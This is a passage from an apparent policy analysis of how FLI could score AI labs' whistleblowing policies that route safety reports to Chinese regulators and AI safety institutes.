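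There is a serious objection to treating Chinese regulators as equivalent. Companies must file their public models with the Cyberspace Administration, and China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes the agency's standards as "worlds away" from what Western labs mean by AI safety. The project tested three approved Chinese chatbots by asking them to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, a question most Western labs would consider harmless. A regulator focused on political content might overlook a report about cyberattacks. It might also welcome a report that a model answers political questions too freely, which is unrelated to the dangers FLI has in mind.

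This is a reason to look closely at what a policy covers, but not to reject Chinese recipients. The researcher needs an authority that can act on her report, and the Cyberspace Administration can. For external reporting, FLI could give full marks to a policy that names the relevant Chinese authorities and explains employees' legal protections. For the separate line on AI safety bodies, it could also require the policy to cover dangerous capabilities and name at least one recipient with the expertise to judge them.

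Such recipients exist in China. Its AI safety institute is a network of research organisations, and Yi Zeng, who sits on FLI's review panel, heads another institute in Beijing. Neither institute is a regulator, so the trade-secret exception for reports to state bodies might not cover disclosures to them. A lab could solve this by permitting staff to share the lab's test results with these institutes in confidence.

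If FLI gave full marks on both lines for reports within China, the highest score a Chinese company could legally reach would rise from 8.7 to 9.4. The score for the copy of Anthropic's policy would rise from 4.6 to 5.4, level with OpenAI's. FLI should still keep the line on disclosure to the media, because it covers cases where a regulator was warned and did nothing.
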